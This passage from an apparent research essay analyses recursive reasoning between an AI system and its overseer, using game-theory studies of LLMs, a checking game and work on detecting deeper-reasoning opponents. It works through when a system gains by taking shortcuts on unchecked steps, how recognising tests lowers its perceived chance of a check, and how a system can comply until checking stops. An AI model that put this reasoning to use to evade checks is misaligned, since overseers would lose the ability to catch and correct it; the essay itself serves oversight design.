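| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

When the prompt stated how many levels to reason, three of the four models were usually right, at depths well beyond what people show. But the people in the earlier experiments had to decide for themselves how far to reason.

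Sonnet 4.6's answers were within one level of the target in 91% to 100% of trials, although it looks much weaker. It began to fall one level short once the target passed level 4, which is where the prompts changed. The prompts described the thinking of opponents up to level 3 in words ("a moderately sophisticated thinker"), but gave the level as a number from level 4 upwards, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from that of the increased depth. When Sonnet wrote out its chain, each best response was correct, but there were too few of them. In two of the games it also did better when it had to infer the level, which would be odd if it couldn't reason that far, so it may just have miscounted.

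### Inferring the level from past choices

The second condition is closer to oversight, because an overseer and a system aren't told each other's level and have to infer it from past behavior. Both usually have less evidence than the models had here, and the overseer sees only the steps it checks. The experiment also used past choices from games against other players, so the opponent wasn't reacting to the model that was studying it.

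The table appears to show a collapse in this condition, at least in the auction and the demand game. The scoring may partly explain this. Zhang and Sarkar had the simulated opponents make mistakes, following the quantal response rule described earlier, to make the histories realistic. But they counted an answer as correct only if it was the best response to the opponent's intended choice, which can differ from the best response to an opponent who makes mistakes.

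In the demand game, a level-1 opponent intends to demand 19. Under the sampling rule for the clearest histories, it demands 19 only 41% of the time, 18 24% of the time and 17 14% of the time. The answer counted as correct, 18, earns an average of 5.9 against this opponent, while a demand of 15 earns 10.5. Against every opponent from level 1 to level 8, some lower demand earns more than the answer counted as correct.

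The auction has the same problem. A level-1 opponent usually bids 1, so the correct answer is 2, which earns 7.4 on average. But because the opponent sometimes bids 2 or 3, a bid of 3 earns more, at 8.1. Against every opponent from level 1 to level 8, the most profitable bid is one above the correct one. The models gave the exact answer in 10% to 18% of auction trials and were within one level of it in 78% to 90%, as one would expect if they had taken the opponents' mistakes into account.

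In a third case, a number-naming task, the models named 70 in 64 of 80 trials when the correct answer was 50. Zhang and Sarkar interpret this as falling back to level 0. But against an opponent who makes mistakes at this rate, naming 70 earns 70, more than the average of about 68.3 from naming 50.

The ring game fits this explanation less well. In that game, the correct answer is also the most profitable one at only four of the nine targets in the table, yet the models chose the correct answer in 55% to 66% of trials. They must often have responded to the opponent's most common choice and ignored the opponent's other choices. The low scores in the auction and the demand game are therefore weak evidence that the models couldn't infer a level, though the study doesn't show that they could. Accuracy fell further with the two noisier kinds of history.

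An overseer does not need to copy this scoring rule. How often the system will take a shortcut matters more than whether it is at level 2 or level 3, and a good estimate of that rate includes the system's mistakes.

### Reasoning or extrapolation

A model that responds well to a history may only be continuing a trend, and may not be reasoning about the other side's reasoning. In *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two by having 50 copies of the same model play a game.

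Each agent has a private value between 0 and 49 and decides in each of six rounds whether to join a public project. An agent that joins receives its private value plus β for every participant, and pays a cost that the researchers announce at the start of the round. The larger β is, the more the decision depends on how many others will join. In equilibrium, the number of participants depends only on the current cost, so the researchers kept the same six costs and changed their order. The order should not affect an agent that reasons from the rules, but an agent that extrapolates from earlier rounds should do better when the costs rise or fall steadily than when they jump around.

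For OpenAI's GPT-5, the table gives the typical gap between the number of participants and the equilibrium number. In the first row, the agents saw a single cost and no history. In the other rows, they saw up to three earlier rounds.

| | β = 0.25 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| One cost, no history | 6.7 | 14.0 |
| Rising costs | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Falling costs | 2.1 | 6.4 |
| Costs that jump from the extremes towards the middle | 7.3 | 14.2 |
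| Costs that jump from the middle towards the extremes | 3.3 | 8.8 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a history largely disappears without a steady trend, and that the models behave more like extrapolators than reasoners. The fourth row supports this, since its gaps are no smaller than those without a history. The last row doesn't, because its costs also jump and the history still brought the group much closer to equilibrium. Alibaba's Qwen3-Plus showed a similar pattern, with generally larger gaps.

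The researchers also ran each order of costs without showing the agents any earlier rounds. The order should then make no difference, but with β at 0.25 the gap ranged from 6.2 for rising costs to 17.2 for costs jumping outwards. Chance or some other feature of the set-up must have caused this variation. It could also have affected the runs in which the agents saw earlier rounds, which makes the comparison less secure.

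The equilibrium is also a questionable standard here, because it is the right prediction only if the other agents follow it, and without a history they clearly didn't. An agent that sees how many others joined at an earlier cost has good reason to extrapolate from that number. This is a form of level-1 prediction, like counting the other agent's past choices in the section on repeated play. Extrapolation does well while the other side keeps behaving as before, but a system that only extrapolates wouldn't anticipate an overseer's change to the inspection rate and would be slow to notice it.

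### Who defects in the last round

Games with a known last round also test how deeply players reason. In the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, defecting has a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so a player can see this without second-level reasoning. Against tit for tat, as shown earlier, a level-1 player defects only in the last round, and each further level makes the first defection one round earlier.

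*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft from June 2026, found no sign of even this first step in small models. It tested versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in a ten-round game for four players. Each player receives 20 tokens a round and can put any number into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player, so the group gains from contributions, but each player would be better off keeping their tokens. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' contributions, averaged at each size, rose slightly.

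The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one. But when the prompt said the current round was the last, it contributed its usual amount at every randomness setting except one. The draft concludes that such a model recalls a contribution level that suits the type of game and keeps to it, without working anything out from the current round.

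Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers, including much stronger ones, in ten-round games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt gave the number of rounds. The models behaved in very different ways at the end:

- Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round 1 and more than 54% of the time through round 9, then never in round 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro also dropped to zero.
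- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 started at 99% or more and still cooperated about 57% of the time in round 10.
- OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round. Only some of Affonso's models collapse to defection at the end, though the draft on Qwen 2.5 implies that they all do.

The Gemini result is good evidence that a model can take the end of a game into account, since a fall from above 54% to zero in one round is very unlikely to be a coincidence. It is weaker evidence of how many levels deep the model reasons. Affonso compares the pattern to building a reputation in order to exploit it later, which would require predicting what the opponent concludes. But a level-1 player facing tit for tat would also cooperate until the last round, and so would a program with the rule "cooperate, but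 defect at the end".

The other two patterns are harder to interpret. A level-10 player would defect in all ten rounds against tit for tat, but so would a player who treats each round as a separate game or one who defects out of habit. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but grants that they may simply not apply backward induction here. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. At those rates, regardless of the round number, it would cooperate 57% of the time in round 10 if its opponents had cooperated in about 59% of ninth rounds. Its last-round cooperation rate alone therefore doesn't show whether it took the end of the game into account.

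The two studies don't contradict each other. They used different games, and the draft suggests that backward induction may appear in models larger than the ones it tested. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the small GPT-5 Nano defects throughout while the much stronger Opus models often cooperate to the end. In Affonso's data, a model's developer accounted for more of the variation in cooperation than its size or reasoning ability did. Most of the strongest models played each pairing only once, so their individual figures are imprecise.

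In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents each choose a quantity, and each one's profit falls as the other's quantity rises. In the last round, an agent moved to 5.25, the exact best response to an opponent who chooses 4.5. One of the agents had chosen 4.5 in the round before. If the agent had expected its opponent to reason about the last round as well, it would have expected 5, the equilibrium quantity, and chosen 5 itself. This looks like one level of prediction, based on the previous round.

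A last-round test also requires the players to know which round is last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its own first version on this point, which had counted cooperation through round 15 as a departure from backward induction even though the prompts didn't give the number of rounds. When players don't know which round is last, cooperating throughout can be an equilibrium.

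None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, all released in September 2026, and results from older models can't be assumed to apply to them. In Affonso's tests, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's smallest models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several generations.

### What stated reasoning can show

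An overseer who can read a system's reasoning can also use it as evidence of how deeply the system reasons about others. If a coding agent writes "this edit will probably get a review", it is predicting the overseer, which takes level 1. If it writes "the reviewer will look hardest at the tests, because she expects shortcuts there", it is predicting an overseer who predicts the agent, which takes level 2.

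Zhang and Sarkar compared what language models said they expected from their opponents with what the models then chose. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each player's reasoning without seeing the final choice and copied out the stated expectation. When the prompt gave the opponent's level, the expectation and the choice nearly always implied the same depth. The true agreement is probably lower, as the researchers acknowledge, because they could compare only trials in which both were clear. Agreement also doesn't prove that the written reasoning produced the choice.

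A model's omissions are less informative than what it writes. In the condition with past choices, the researchers recorded how often a model wrote that its opponent was reasoning about the model's choice.

| | DeepSeek v4 Pro | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with such a statement | 65.7% | 39.3% | 28.3% | 6.0% |
| Accuracy with it | 21.4% | 20.6% | 29.6% | 40.3% |
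| Accuracy without it | 10.4% | 15.7% | 12.4% | 19.3% |

Each model was more accurate in the trials with a statement. The statement may not have helped, since a clear history could make a model both more accurate and more likely to describe its opponent. Zhang and Sarkar add that the better models make such statements more often, but their figures don't support this. Sonnet 4.6 made by far the fewest statements, so an overseer who judged depth by what the models wrote would have ranked it last. Yet averaged over all trials, it was right about 21% of the time, while the other three were right between 17% and 18% of the time.

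This problem grows as reasoning becomes harder to read. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had decreased. If such a model wrote about what its overseer expects, that would still be evidence of depth, but if it didn't, the overseer could infer very little and would have to rely more on the model's behaviour.

### What recognising a test shows

Some models remark during an evaluation that they seem to be in a test. A model can recognise a test without predicting anything about its developers, so the remark doesn't show that it is reasoning deeply about them. A level-0 system might have learned to write more carefully whenever a task looks like an exam. If the system also expects closer inspection in a test and behaves better because of it, it is reasoning at level 1.

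The checking game shows how much a level-1 system can do with this ability. Suppose that half of all tasks are tests, that the overseer checks every step of a test and 10% of the steps in ordinary tasks, and that the system tells the two apart with accuracy r. When a task looks ordinary, the chance of a check at each step is

(1 − r) × 1 + r × 0.1 = 1 − 0.9r.

A shortcut is worthwhile when the chance of a check is below 25%, which happens when the accuracy r is above about 83%. At an accuracy of 80%, the chance of a check is 28% and the system always complies. At 90%, the chance is 19%, and the system takes shortcuts whenever a task looks ordinary. Its behaviour has changed, but it still reasons at level 1. A developer who saw only the new shortcuts might wrongly conclude that the system had begun to reason more deeply.

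Evidence for level 2 would have to show that the system behaves well in a test *because* of what the developer will conclude from it, for example that later tasks need fewer checks. To look for this, a developer could tell the system in some tests that the results will affect later checking and in others that they won't, keeping the penalty for a shortcut the same. A level-1 system would behave the same way in both, because its chance of being caught is the same. A level-2 system that plans beyond the test would have an extra reason to comply when the results affect later checking.

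The notices in the earlier *Truthgate* experiment don't provide such evidence. Even if the model cheated less because it expected a review, that would require only one level of prediction.

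## What happens when one side reasons more deeply than the other

Tests may not reveal how deeply a system reasons about its overseer, so an overseer may have to supervise a system that reasons more deeply than the overseer does. If all the overseer's models of the system stop at a lower level than the system actually uses, the overseer will never identify the system correctly, however long it watches.

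### Where the limit comes from

The argument has four steps:

1. An agent at level k has models of agents at levels 0 to k − 1, and of no others.
2. Bayes' rule moves probability towards the models that predicted the evidence best, but a model that starts with no probability never gains any.
3. The other agent is at level k or above.
4. The first agent therefore never gives any probability to the correct model, whatever it observes.

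A wrong belief about how deeply the other side reasons can be harmless. With the anchors used earlier, a level-5 system in the checking game takes the shortcut, just as a level-1 system does. A level-2 overseer who mistakes the level-5 system for a level-1 system therefore still correctly checks. The shallower agent loses only if its models mispredict the other agent in a way that affects its decision. To exploit such an error deliberately, the deeper agent must also know what those models are.

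Alon and colleagues say the limit comes from logic, because of the self-reference problem described in the second section. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cite a 1996 proof that any agent a computer can run may perform suboptimally against some opponents. Such results mean no agent can be ready for every opponent, but it can still be ready for a particular one that reasons more deeply. This depends first on which models of its opponent it considers. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's framework also allows simple rules at every level, such as a finite-state controller, which switches between a few fixed ways of acting depending on what it observes. Such a rule can match a deeper agent's behaviour without any of its reasoning.

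In the section on repeated play, a level-1 overseer expected the system to always comply (80%) or always take shortcuts (20%). It lost heavily to a level-2 system that complied until the first check and took shortcuts from then on. Suppose the overseer now assigns 5% to this exact pattern and 75% to constant compliance. If the first check finds compliance, the probability of the pattern rises to 5/80, or about 6%. That is too low to justify a second check for the next step alone. But the check is worthwhile if at least four steps remain, because if it found a shortcut, the overseer could check all the later steps too. The overseer is still at level 1, because the added pattern is a fixed rule that involves no prediction. However, a system that knew about the addition could comply until the second check and take shortcuts afterward, so the overseer has prepared for only one deeper system.

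### A bargaining game with unequal depth

In a study published in February 2026, Alon and colleagues look for a more general defence. In their main game, a sender receives 1 unit of money in each of twelve rounds and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. They divide the money that way if the receiver accepts, and otherwise neither gets anything for that round.

The receiver is at level 1 and knows of three types of sender, all at level 0. One makes random offers. The other two offer less after an acceptance and more after a refusal, but one insists on keeping at least a tenth of the money and the other at least half. The receiver does well against these two because it quickly identifies them from their offers, then refuses low offers for as long as refusing gets the sender to offer more.

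The receiver's models don't include a level-2 sender. The sender profits from the receiver's mistaken beliefs about it and keeps, on average, 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects, depending on the share the sender insists on.

The receiver could respond by adding a level, but Alon and colleagues warn that this could start a computationally demanding arms race. They instead give the receiver a way to notice that something is wrong without understanding what.

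### Checking whether any model fits

Bayes' rule alone can't show an overseer that all its models fit the evidence poorly, because it only compares them with one another. Suppose an overseer considers only two possibilities, that the system takes shortcuts at 2% of steps or at 10%, and thinks them equally likely. It reads twenty randomly chosen steps and finds eight shortcuts. This evidence favours the 10% rate by about 140,000 to 1, so the overseer becomes practically certain of it and, since 10% is below the 20% threshold, stops checking. Yet a system with that rate would produce eight or more shortcuts in twenty steps only about once in 2,400 tries, so the 10% model also fits the evidence poorly.

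The defence adds the missing comparison. As the game goes on, the receiver simulates 200 possible histories for every type of sender it knows and puts each type through two checks:

- **Actions.** A program compresses the observed series of offers and each simulated series. Repetitive series compress further, so this gives a rough measure of how regular the offers are. The type fails if the observed series is too regular or too irregular compared with the simulated ones.
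- **Rewards.** The type fails if the receiver's total so far is unusually high or low for a game against that type.

A type that fails either check is ruled out for the rest of the game. When no type is left, the receiver stops predicting and switches to a protective policy. In the bargaining game, it refuses every further offer, so both players get nothing from then on. In a second game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, it picks the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In that game, a level-3 player won 2 points a round from a level-2 player without this defence, but both ended up with 0 when the level-2 player had it.

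The defence doesn't depend on secrecy. In the simulations, the deeper player knows exactly how the defence works and can delay an alarm. But to do so, it has to act more like a type the receiver knows and let the receiver earn closer to what it would earn with that type, which reduces the deeper player's gains.

An overseer could compare actions in this way, but it usually couldn't compare rewards, because it doesn't immediately learn how much it lost from an unchecked step. Payoffs in the second game are also hidden until the end, and comparing actions was enough to raise the alarm there. An overseer is still worse off than the player in that game, because the player sees every move and the overseer sees only the steps it checks. It has to choose some of those steps at random to get a representative sample.

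### How well the defence worked

Alon and colleagues tried five degrees of strictness for each check and ran each of the 25 combinations 50 times, though the caption to their chart of rewards gives 20 runs. The table shows the receiver's average reward per round.

| Sender | Comparison value | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | About 0.4 at the most lenient settings, less at strict ones |
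| Level 2, insists on a tenth | 0.1 | About 0.2 at best, but some settings cut the reward by more than half |
| Level 2, insists on half | 0.1 | Above 0.1 only at the most lenient setting |

The random sender is harmless, but the defence often raised a false alarm against it. The probability of one by the end of the game was below 50% at the most lenient setting and close to 100% at the strictest. Alon and colleagues call the mechanism overly aggressive. No single setting was best against all three senders.

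They emphasise that the outcomes were more equal. In one example, the ratio of the sender's total to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. But the gap can also shrink because both players earn less, as happened with the sender that insists on half. With the defence, the receiver earns at least about 0.1 less per round against a random sender and at most about 0.1 more against a level-2 sender. The defence therefore raises the receiver's average reward only if level-2 senders are at least as common as random ones.

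False alarms matter less in the checking game because the protective policy is to check every step, which limits the overseer's loss to 1 a step and still gets the work done. Even so, an alarm that goes off too easily is useless. Suppose that 5% of systems are dangerous, meaning that the overseer can't model them and they take a shortcut whenever nobody checks, while the rest always comply. If the alarm flags 90% of the dangerous systems and 10% of the harmless ones, 32% of flagged systems are dangerous. This is above the 20% threshold, so the overseer should check every step of a flagged system. If the alarm flagged half of the harmless systems, only 9% of flagged systems would be dangerous, and the overseer should ignore it. In the bargaining game, even the most lenient setting only kept the false alarm rate somewhere below half.

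Alon and colleagues suggest applying the same idea to the output of language models, but they have not tested it there.

### When the mismatch has another cause

The defence treats a mismatch between predicted and observed behaviour as a sign that the other side reasons more deeply than the receiver's models allow. Alon and colleagues assume that these models are wrong only in their limited depth, and that the receiver knows the possible level-0 types, their goals and how often they make errors. An overseer knows none of this for certain. In the earlier example with eight shortcuts in twenty steps, the system might simply take shortcuts 40% of the time out of habit. It would then be at level 0, and the overseer would have misjudged only how often it takes shortcuts.

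A coding agent may also behave differently for innocent reasons, such as a harder task than usual or an unfamiliar programming language. Alon and colleagues mention that a partner that is more generous than expected also sets off the reward check. Their receiver would even raise the alarm over an agent *below* the level it models, because it considers only one level. They propose having it consider all the lower levels and replacing the pass-or-fail result with a degree of fit.

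The cause of an alarm matters more for some responses than for others. Checking every step protects the overseer whether the system is strategic, careless or broken. Refusing all further cooperation makes sense mainly as a deterrent, and a system that isn't predicting the overseer can't be deterred. An overseer who gets an alarm should therefore start checking more steps immediately, but look for the cause before concluding that the system is deceiving anyone.

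The checks can also miss a deeper agent, which may imitate a familiar type well enough to pass both. Frequent errors by agents of every type make detection harder too, because almost any behaviour will then fit some model.

### Reading strategy into accidents

An overseer can also overestimate how deeply the other side reasons. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* tested a level-3 receiver in the same twelve-round game. This receiver assumes that a sender is either a calculating level-2 agent or random, and doesn't consider the simple senders that raise their offers after a refusal. It needed five rounds on average to recognise a random sender, compared with two for a level-1 receiver, because it first had to rule out a calculating one.

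It did worse with the simple senders. Their low opening offers didn't look calculated, so the receiver decided they were random and that refusing would achieve nothing, and it accepted most of them. Since these senders improve an offer only after a refusal, the receiver never saw evidence against its belief. Like the shallow receiver, it failed because its set of models lacked the correct one, but here the missing model was that of a simple sender.

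The expected error rate also affected how the receiver interpreted random offers. When the simulated players acted precisely, it suspected a plan. When they made many more errors, it attributed random offers to error, although it still misidentified the sender. An example from the checking game shows why. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is strategic and takes a shortcut after 90% of unchecked steps, and a 90% chance that it is careless. The overseer then finds a shortcut after an unchecked step. If careless systems take shortcuts by mistake at 10% of steps, the probability that the system is strategic rises to 50%. If the overseer wrongly believes that rate is only 1%, its estimate rises to 91%.

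How much this mistake matters depends on the payoffs. Suppose the strategic system is the level-1 system from the second section, which takes shortcuts at 90% of steps after an unchecked step and 10% after a check. An overseer that is sure it faces this system checks every second step and loses 0.75 a step on average. It loses the same amount if the system is actually careless and takes shortcuts at a constant 10% of steps, in which case never checking would lose 0.5. But an overseer that never checks because it wrongly thinks the system is careless loses 4.5 a step. With these numbers, the overseer should treat the system as strategic if there is more than about a 6% chance that it is. Unlike the receiver in the bargaining game, which could not test its belief this way, an overseer that does this will also find out fairly soon if it is wrong, because it keeps checking at the steps where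 a strategic system would take shortcuts.

Dai and colleagues also found that reasoning too deeply hurt performance only moderately. Against a level-0 opponent, their learning agent did best at level 1. It did worse at levels 2 and 3, but still better than at level 0. They suggest that the deeper reasoning at least helped it avoid actions that are poor whatever the opponent does.

It is less clear whether people make this error by reasoning too deeply. *Paranoid thinking and perceived competitive intention* reports that participants with higher paranoia scores were more likely to suspect harmful intentions in a player who divided money, even when harming them would have cost that player money. It attributes this to a generally lower threshold for detecting threats, which is closer to oversensitivity than to extra levels of reasoning. The review *How does insecure attachment lead to paranoia?*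 reports that the few existing studies found no association between paranoia and mentalising (reasoning about mental states). Those studies were small, so they don't settle the question.

Capability is not a reliable sign that an AI system reasons deeply about its overseer. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), as its title indicates, distinguishes influencing people successfully from planning around their mental states. Even a very capable system may take a shortcut simply because it misread the instructions.

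### Predicting from behaviour alone

Shallow agents are limited in how well they can identify another agent's reasoning, but an overseer may not need to identify it. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that simple rule-following machines can reach the same outcomes as cooperation and conflict without modeling another mind. In *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy*, some agents learned directly which of their own actions were worth most. Agents with deeper models usually did better, but the advantage was sometimes barely noticeable, and an inaccurate deep model could be worse than no model.

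This shows that shallow agents can often do well, but not that they can resist an agent trying to exploit them. As in the repeated-play example, a system that reasons more deeply than its overseer can behave well until the overseer stops checking.

Behavioural prediction carries over to oversight better if the overseer keeps checking at random throughout the task. The checks then eventually reveal a change in the system's behaviour, whatever reasoning produced it. Near the end of a task, there may be too few checks left to detect a change. Records from other tasks help only if the system behaves the same way in those tasks.

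### Policies that need no prediction

As shown earlier, reasoning more deeply gives the system no advantage against an overseer who checks every step, or who commits to checking at random at a rate the system knows. In the second game of Alon and colleagues, the protective policy also held a deeper opponent to 0. So the shallower side does not have to lose in games where a safe policy exists. The bargaining game is less favourable, because the only protective policy in the study gives the receiver nothing.

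This reply applies well when the system only reasons more deeply than its overseer, but poorly when the system is also much better at the task, because the overseer has to be able to recognise a shortcut. Overman and Bayati cite a 2024 study in which weaker language models could judge stronger ones in some settings but failed when the gap in ability became too large. In a game about backdoors hidden in code, Engels and colleagues estimate a 10.0% chance of successful oversight when the system is rated 400 points above its overseer, and a lower chance for stronger systems.

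Their figure is the chance of winning a whole contest, so it doesn't translate directly into a detection rate. But suppose an overseer in the checking game noticed only 10% of the shortcuts it checked. Even if it checked every step, that would be well below the 25% needed to deter the system. At each shortcut, the overseer would lose 1 for the check and an average of 4.5 from usually missing the shortcut, for a total of 5.5, which is more than it would lose by not checking. More levels of prediction wouldn't help much. The overseer would need better tools for examining the work, or would need to keep the system away from tasks whose results it can't judge.

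### Spreading belief over several levels

An overseer who is unsure of the system's level can spread its belief over several levels, as in the cognitive hierarchy model. This is a good remedy for expecting too much depth. With this mixture, the level-3 receiver would have had the simple senders among its models and could have learned to refuse their low offers. The receiver's designers recommend this change, but Alon notes in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* that it remains computationally demanding. How an agent should adapt its depth to its partner is still an open question in his research.

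The mixture alone does not help the overseer predict a system that reasons more deeply than every model in it. An overseer with models up to level 5 can recognise more systems than one with models up to level 1, but it still assigns no probability to a level-6 system. The system's written reasoning may help the overseer choose how many levels to include. But if the system's actions imply more depth than its written reasoning expresses, an overseer who relied on that reasoning would include too few levels.

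The overseer can also reserve some probability for a system that none of its models describes, and assume the worst about it. Suppose the known models together predict shortcuts at 5% of steps, and the overseer assumes that an unknown system would take one at every step. It should then check whenever the reserved probability exceeds about 16%. The comparison of actions from the bargaining game can help set the reserved probability, which can stay small if the known models fit well but should grow until the overseer checks every step if they all fit badly.

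## Whether two agents can predict each other exactly

A system may reason one level further than its overseer's models cover, however many levels that is. Two agents could avoid this only if their nested predictions had no top level, or if each could learn the other's policy without counting levels. Economists and computer scientists have studied both ideas since the 1980s. Mutual prediction without a top level is consistent, but the proofs concern idealised agents that no computer can run exactly. These agents must also make some choices at random.

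### Beliefs without a last level

Common knowledge involves infinitely many levels of knowing what the other side knows, but nobody has to work through them one at a time. If a developer announces a checking rate to two people in the same room, and each can see the other listening, the rate becomes common knowledge at once.

Uncertain beliefs can also be nested without end. Suppose the overseer may have a tool that detects rewritten tests. The system's first-order belief is the probability it assigns to the overseer having the tool. The overseer's second-order belief assigns a probability to each first-order belief the system might have. The system's third-order belief does the same for the overseer's second-order beliefs, and so on. Game theorists call the whole sequence a belief hierarchy.

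In 1985, Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a universal type space, a mathematical structure that contains every coherent hierarchy of this kind. Each type represents one complete hierarchy and specifies a single probability distribution over the unknown fact and the other side's types. A short description can therefore specify infinitely many levels. Suppose the system has only one possible type, which gives the tool a probability of 70%. The overseer is then certain of the system's belief, the system is certain that the overseer is certain, and the same holds at every higher level.

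The universal type space keeps every level, unlike an interactive POMDP, but it only describes beliefs. Those beliefs may be wrong, and an agent still has to find its best action.

### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that even a long finite chain of "I know that you know" can lead to very different behaviour from common knowledge. The payoffs below come from a version in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014), in which two generals each decide whether to attack a common enemy.

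| | Other general attacks | Other general holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a weak enemy | 1 | −2 |
| Attack a strong enemy | −2 | −2 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

The enemy is equally likely to be weak or strong, and only General 1 finds out which. If the enemy is weak, the generals' computers exchange messages automatically. General 1's computer sends the first message, General 2's computer confirms it, and they keep confirming each other's confirmations until a message goes missing. If each message has a 1% chance of going missing, the computers send an average of 100 messages when the enemy is weak.

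Attacking a weak enemy gains 1 if the other general joins in and loses 2 if not, so it is worthwhile only if the other attacks with a probability of at least two-thirds. The generals can reason as follows:

1. If the enemy is strong, General 1 holds back.
2. If General 2 has received nothing, there is a 99% chance that the enemy is strong, so General 2 holds back.
3. Suppose General 1 has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either the message went missing (1%), or it arrived and the confirmation went missing (99% of 1%, or 0.99%). The message is therefore slightly more likely to have gone missing, at 50.3%, and General 2 then holds back. The chance that General 2 attacks is at most 49.7%, so General 1 holds back too.
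4. Suppose General 2 has received one message and nothing since. There is a 50.3% chance that the confirmation went missing, which leaves General 1 in the position described in step 3. General 2 therefore holds back.

The same argument applies after two or more messages. Even after hundreds of confirmations, both generals hold back and get 0, although both know that the enemy is weak and that a joint attack would give each of them 1. If the weakness were common knowledge, attacking together would be an equilibrium.

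A more reliable network doesn't help. Even if only one message in a million is lost, a general who hears nothing more should think it slightly more likely that their last message was lost than that the reply was, because the reply could be lost only if their message had arrived.

Fewer confirmations would help the generals coordinate. If the computers sent only the first message, with no replies, General 1 would think it 99% likely that General 2 had received it. Attacking would then give General 1 an average payoff of 0.97, and General 2 could safely attack on receiving the message. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) shows a related way to restore coordination, using a mediator who informs both players symmetrically. With the payoffs above and independent messages from the mediator, each player who hears the news can attack as long as no more than a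 third of messages are lost.

An overseer who commits to a checking rate doesn't have this problem, because the system only needs to know the rate. The problem would arise if an overseer and a system had to switch to a new procedure together and either would lose by switching alone. One announcement that each sees the other receive would then be more useful than a long exchange of acknowledgements.

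### Generals who stop reasoning

Rubinstein doubted that real people would fail to coordinate after a very large number of messages. Strzalecki explains this intuition with agents who reason to a limited depth. Under a fairly general assumption about what these agents believe, he proves that some finite number of messages is enough for agents of every depth to coordinate.

In the level-k model, suppose a level-0 general always attacks. A level-1 general then attacks whenever he knows the enemy is weak. If General 1 is level-2, he expects General 2 to be level-1 and to hold back if he has received no message, so General 1 waits for a confirmation. The table gives the number of messages a general's own computer must have sent before he attacks.

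| Level | General 1 | General 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |

The number of messages needed keeps growing with the level, so no fixed number is enough for all levels in this model. In the cognitive hierarchy model, even the deepest reasoners still expect some opponents to be at the lowest levels. With the same level-0 general and an average level of 1.5, every general above level 0 attacks once General 1 has received one confirmation.

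Strzalecki's theorem shows that coordination is possible, not guaranteed. His level-0 players may do anything, and the result depends on what they are assumed to do. If a level-0 general tossed a coin, a level-1 general would expect an attack only half the time and hold back. Generals at all higher levels would also hold back, however many messages arrived.

The theorem shows that the generals' failure to coordinate depends on each general expecting the other to carry the induction through to the end, even though each additional confirmation brings them closer to common knowledge. The failure disappears if enough generals stop early or expect others to, even if a small share of them reason without limit. Other economists have kept the assumption of unlimited reasoning and redefined closeness between beliefs so that even many confirmations leave the generals far from common knowledge.

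Strzalecki cites an experiment by Camerer in which people playing a variant of the game coordinated after a certain number of messages. As they repeated the game, they needed more and more messages, until coordination became impossible. Practice therefore moved them towards Rubinstein's result, so limited depth explains people's early play better than their play after practice.

### Learning the other's policy

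In repeated play, each side can learn from what the other does, and may not need to reason through the levels. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, from 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave conditions under which this works:

- The players repeat the same game without end, and each sees every action.
- Each player knows its own payoffs and plays a best response to its beliefs about the others.
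- Each player's beliefs satisfy the grain-of-truth condition, so they give a positive probability, however small, to the policies the others actually follow.

For any ε above zero, play then almost certainly reaches a time after which it stays within ε of an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. The theorem also holds under the slightly weaker condition that players give a positive probability to anything that has a positive probability of happening.

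The proof relies on the result that a Bayesian player's predictions eventually match the true probabilities if its prior includes the truth. A best response to nearly correct predictions is then nearly a best response to the other players' real policies.

An overseer can make few wrong predictions even if it initially assigns a very low probability to the system's true policy. Suppose the overseer sees every step, the system follows a fixed, deterministic policy, and the overseer always predicts whichever of two possible actions it considers more likely. Each wrong prediction at least doubles the probability of the true policy, because the policies that predicted wrongly are ruled out. If that probability starts at 1%, it can double at most six times without exceeding 100%, so the overseer makes at most six mistakes. If it starts at one in a million, the limit is 19.

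The theorem doesn't determine when those mistakes occur. A policy that behaves like a harmless one for a thousand steps can cause its first mistake at step 1,001. The overseer in the checking game also doesn't meet the condition that each player sees every action, because it sees only the steps it checks and learns nothing more if it stops checking.

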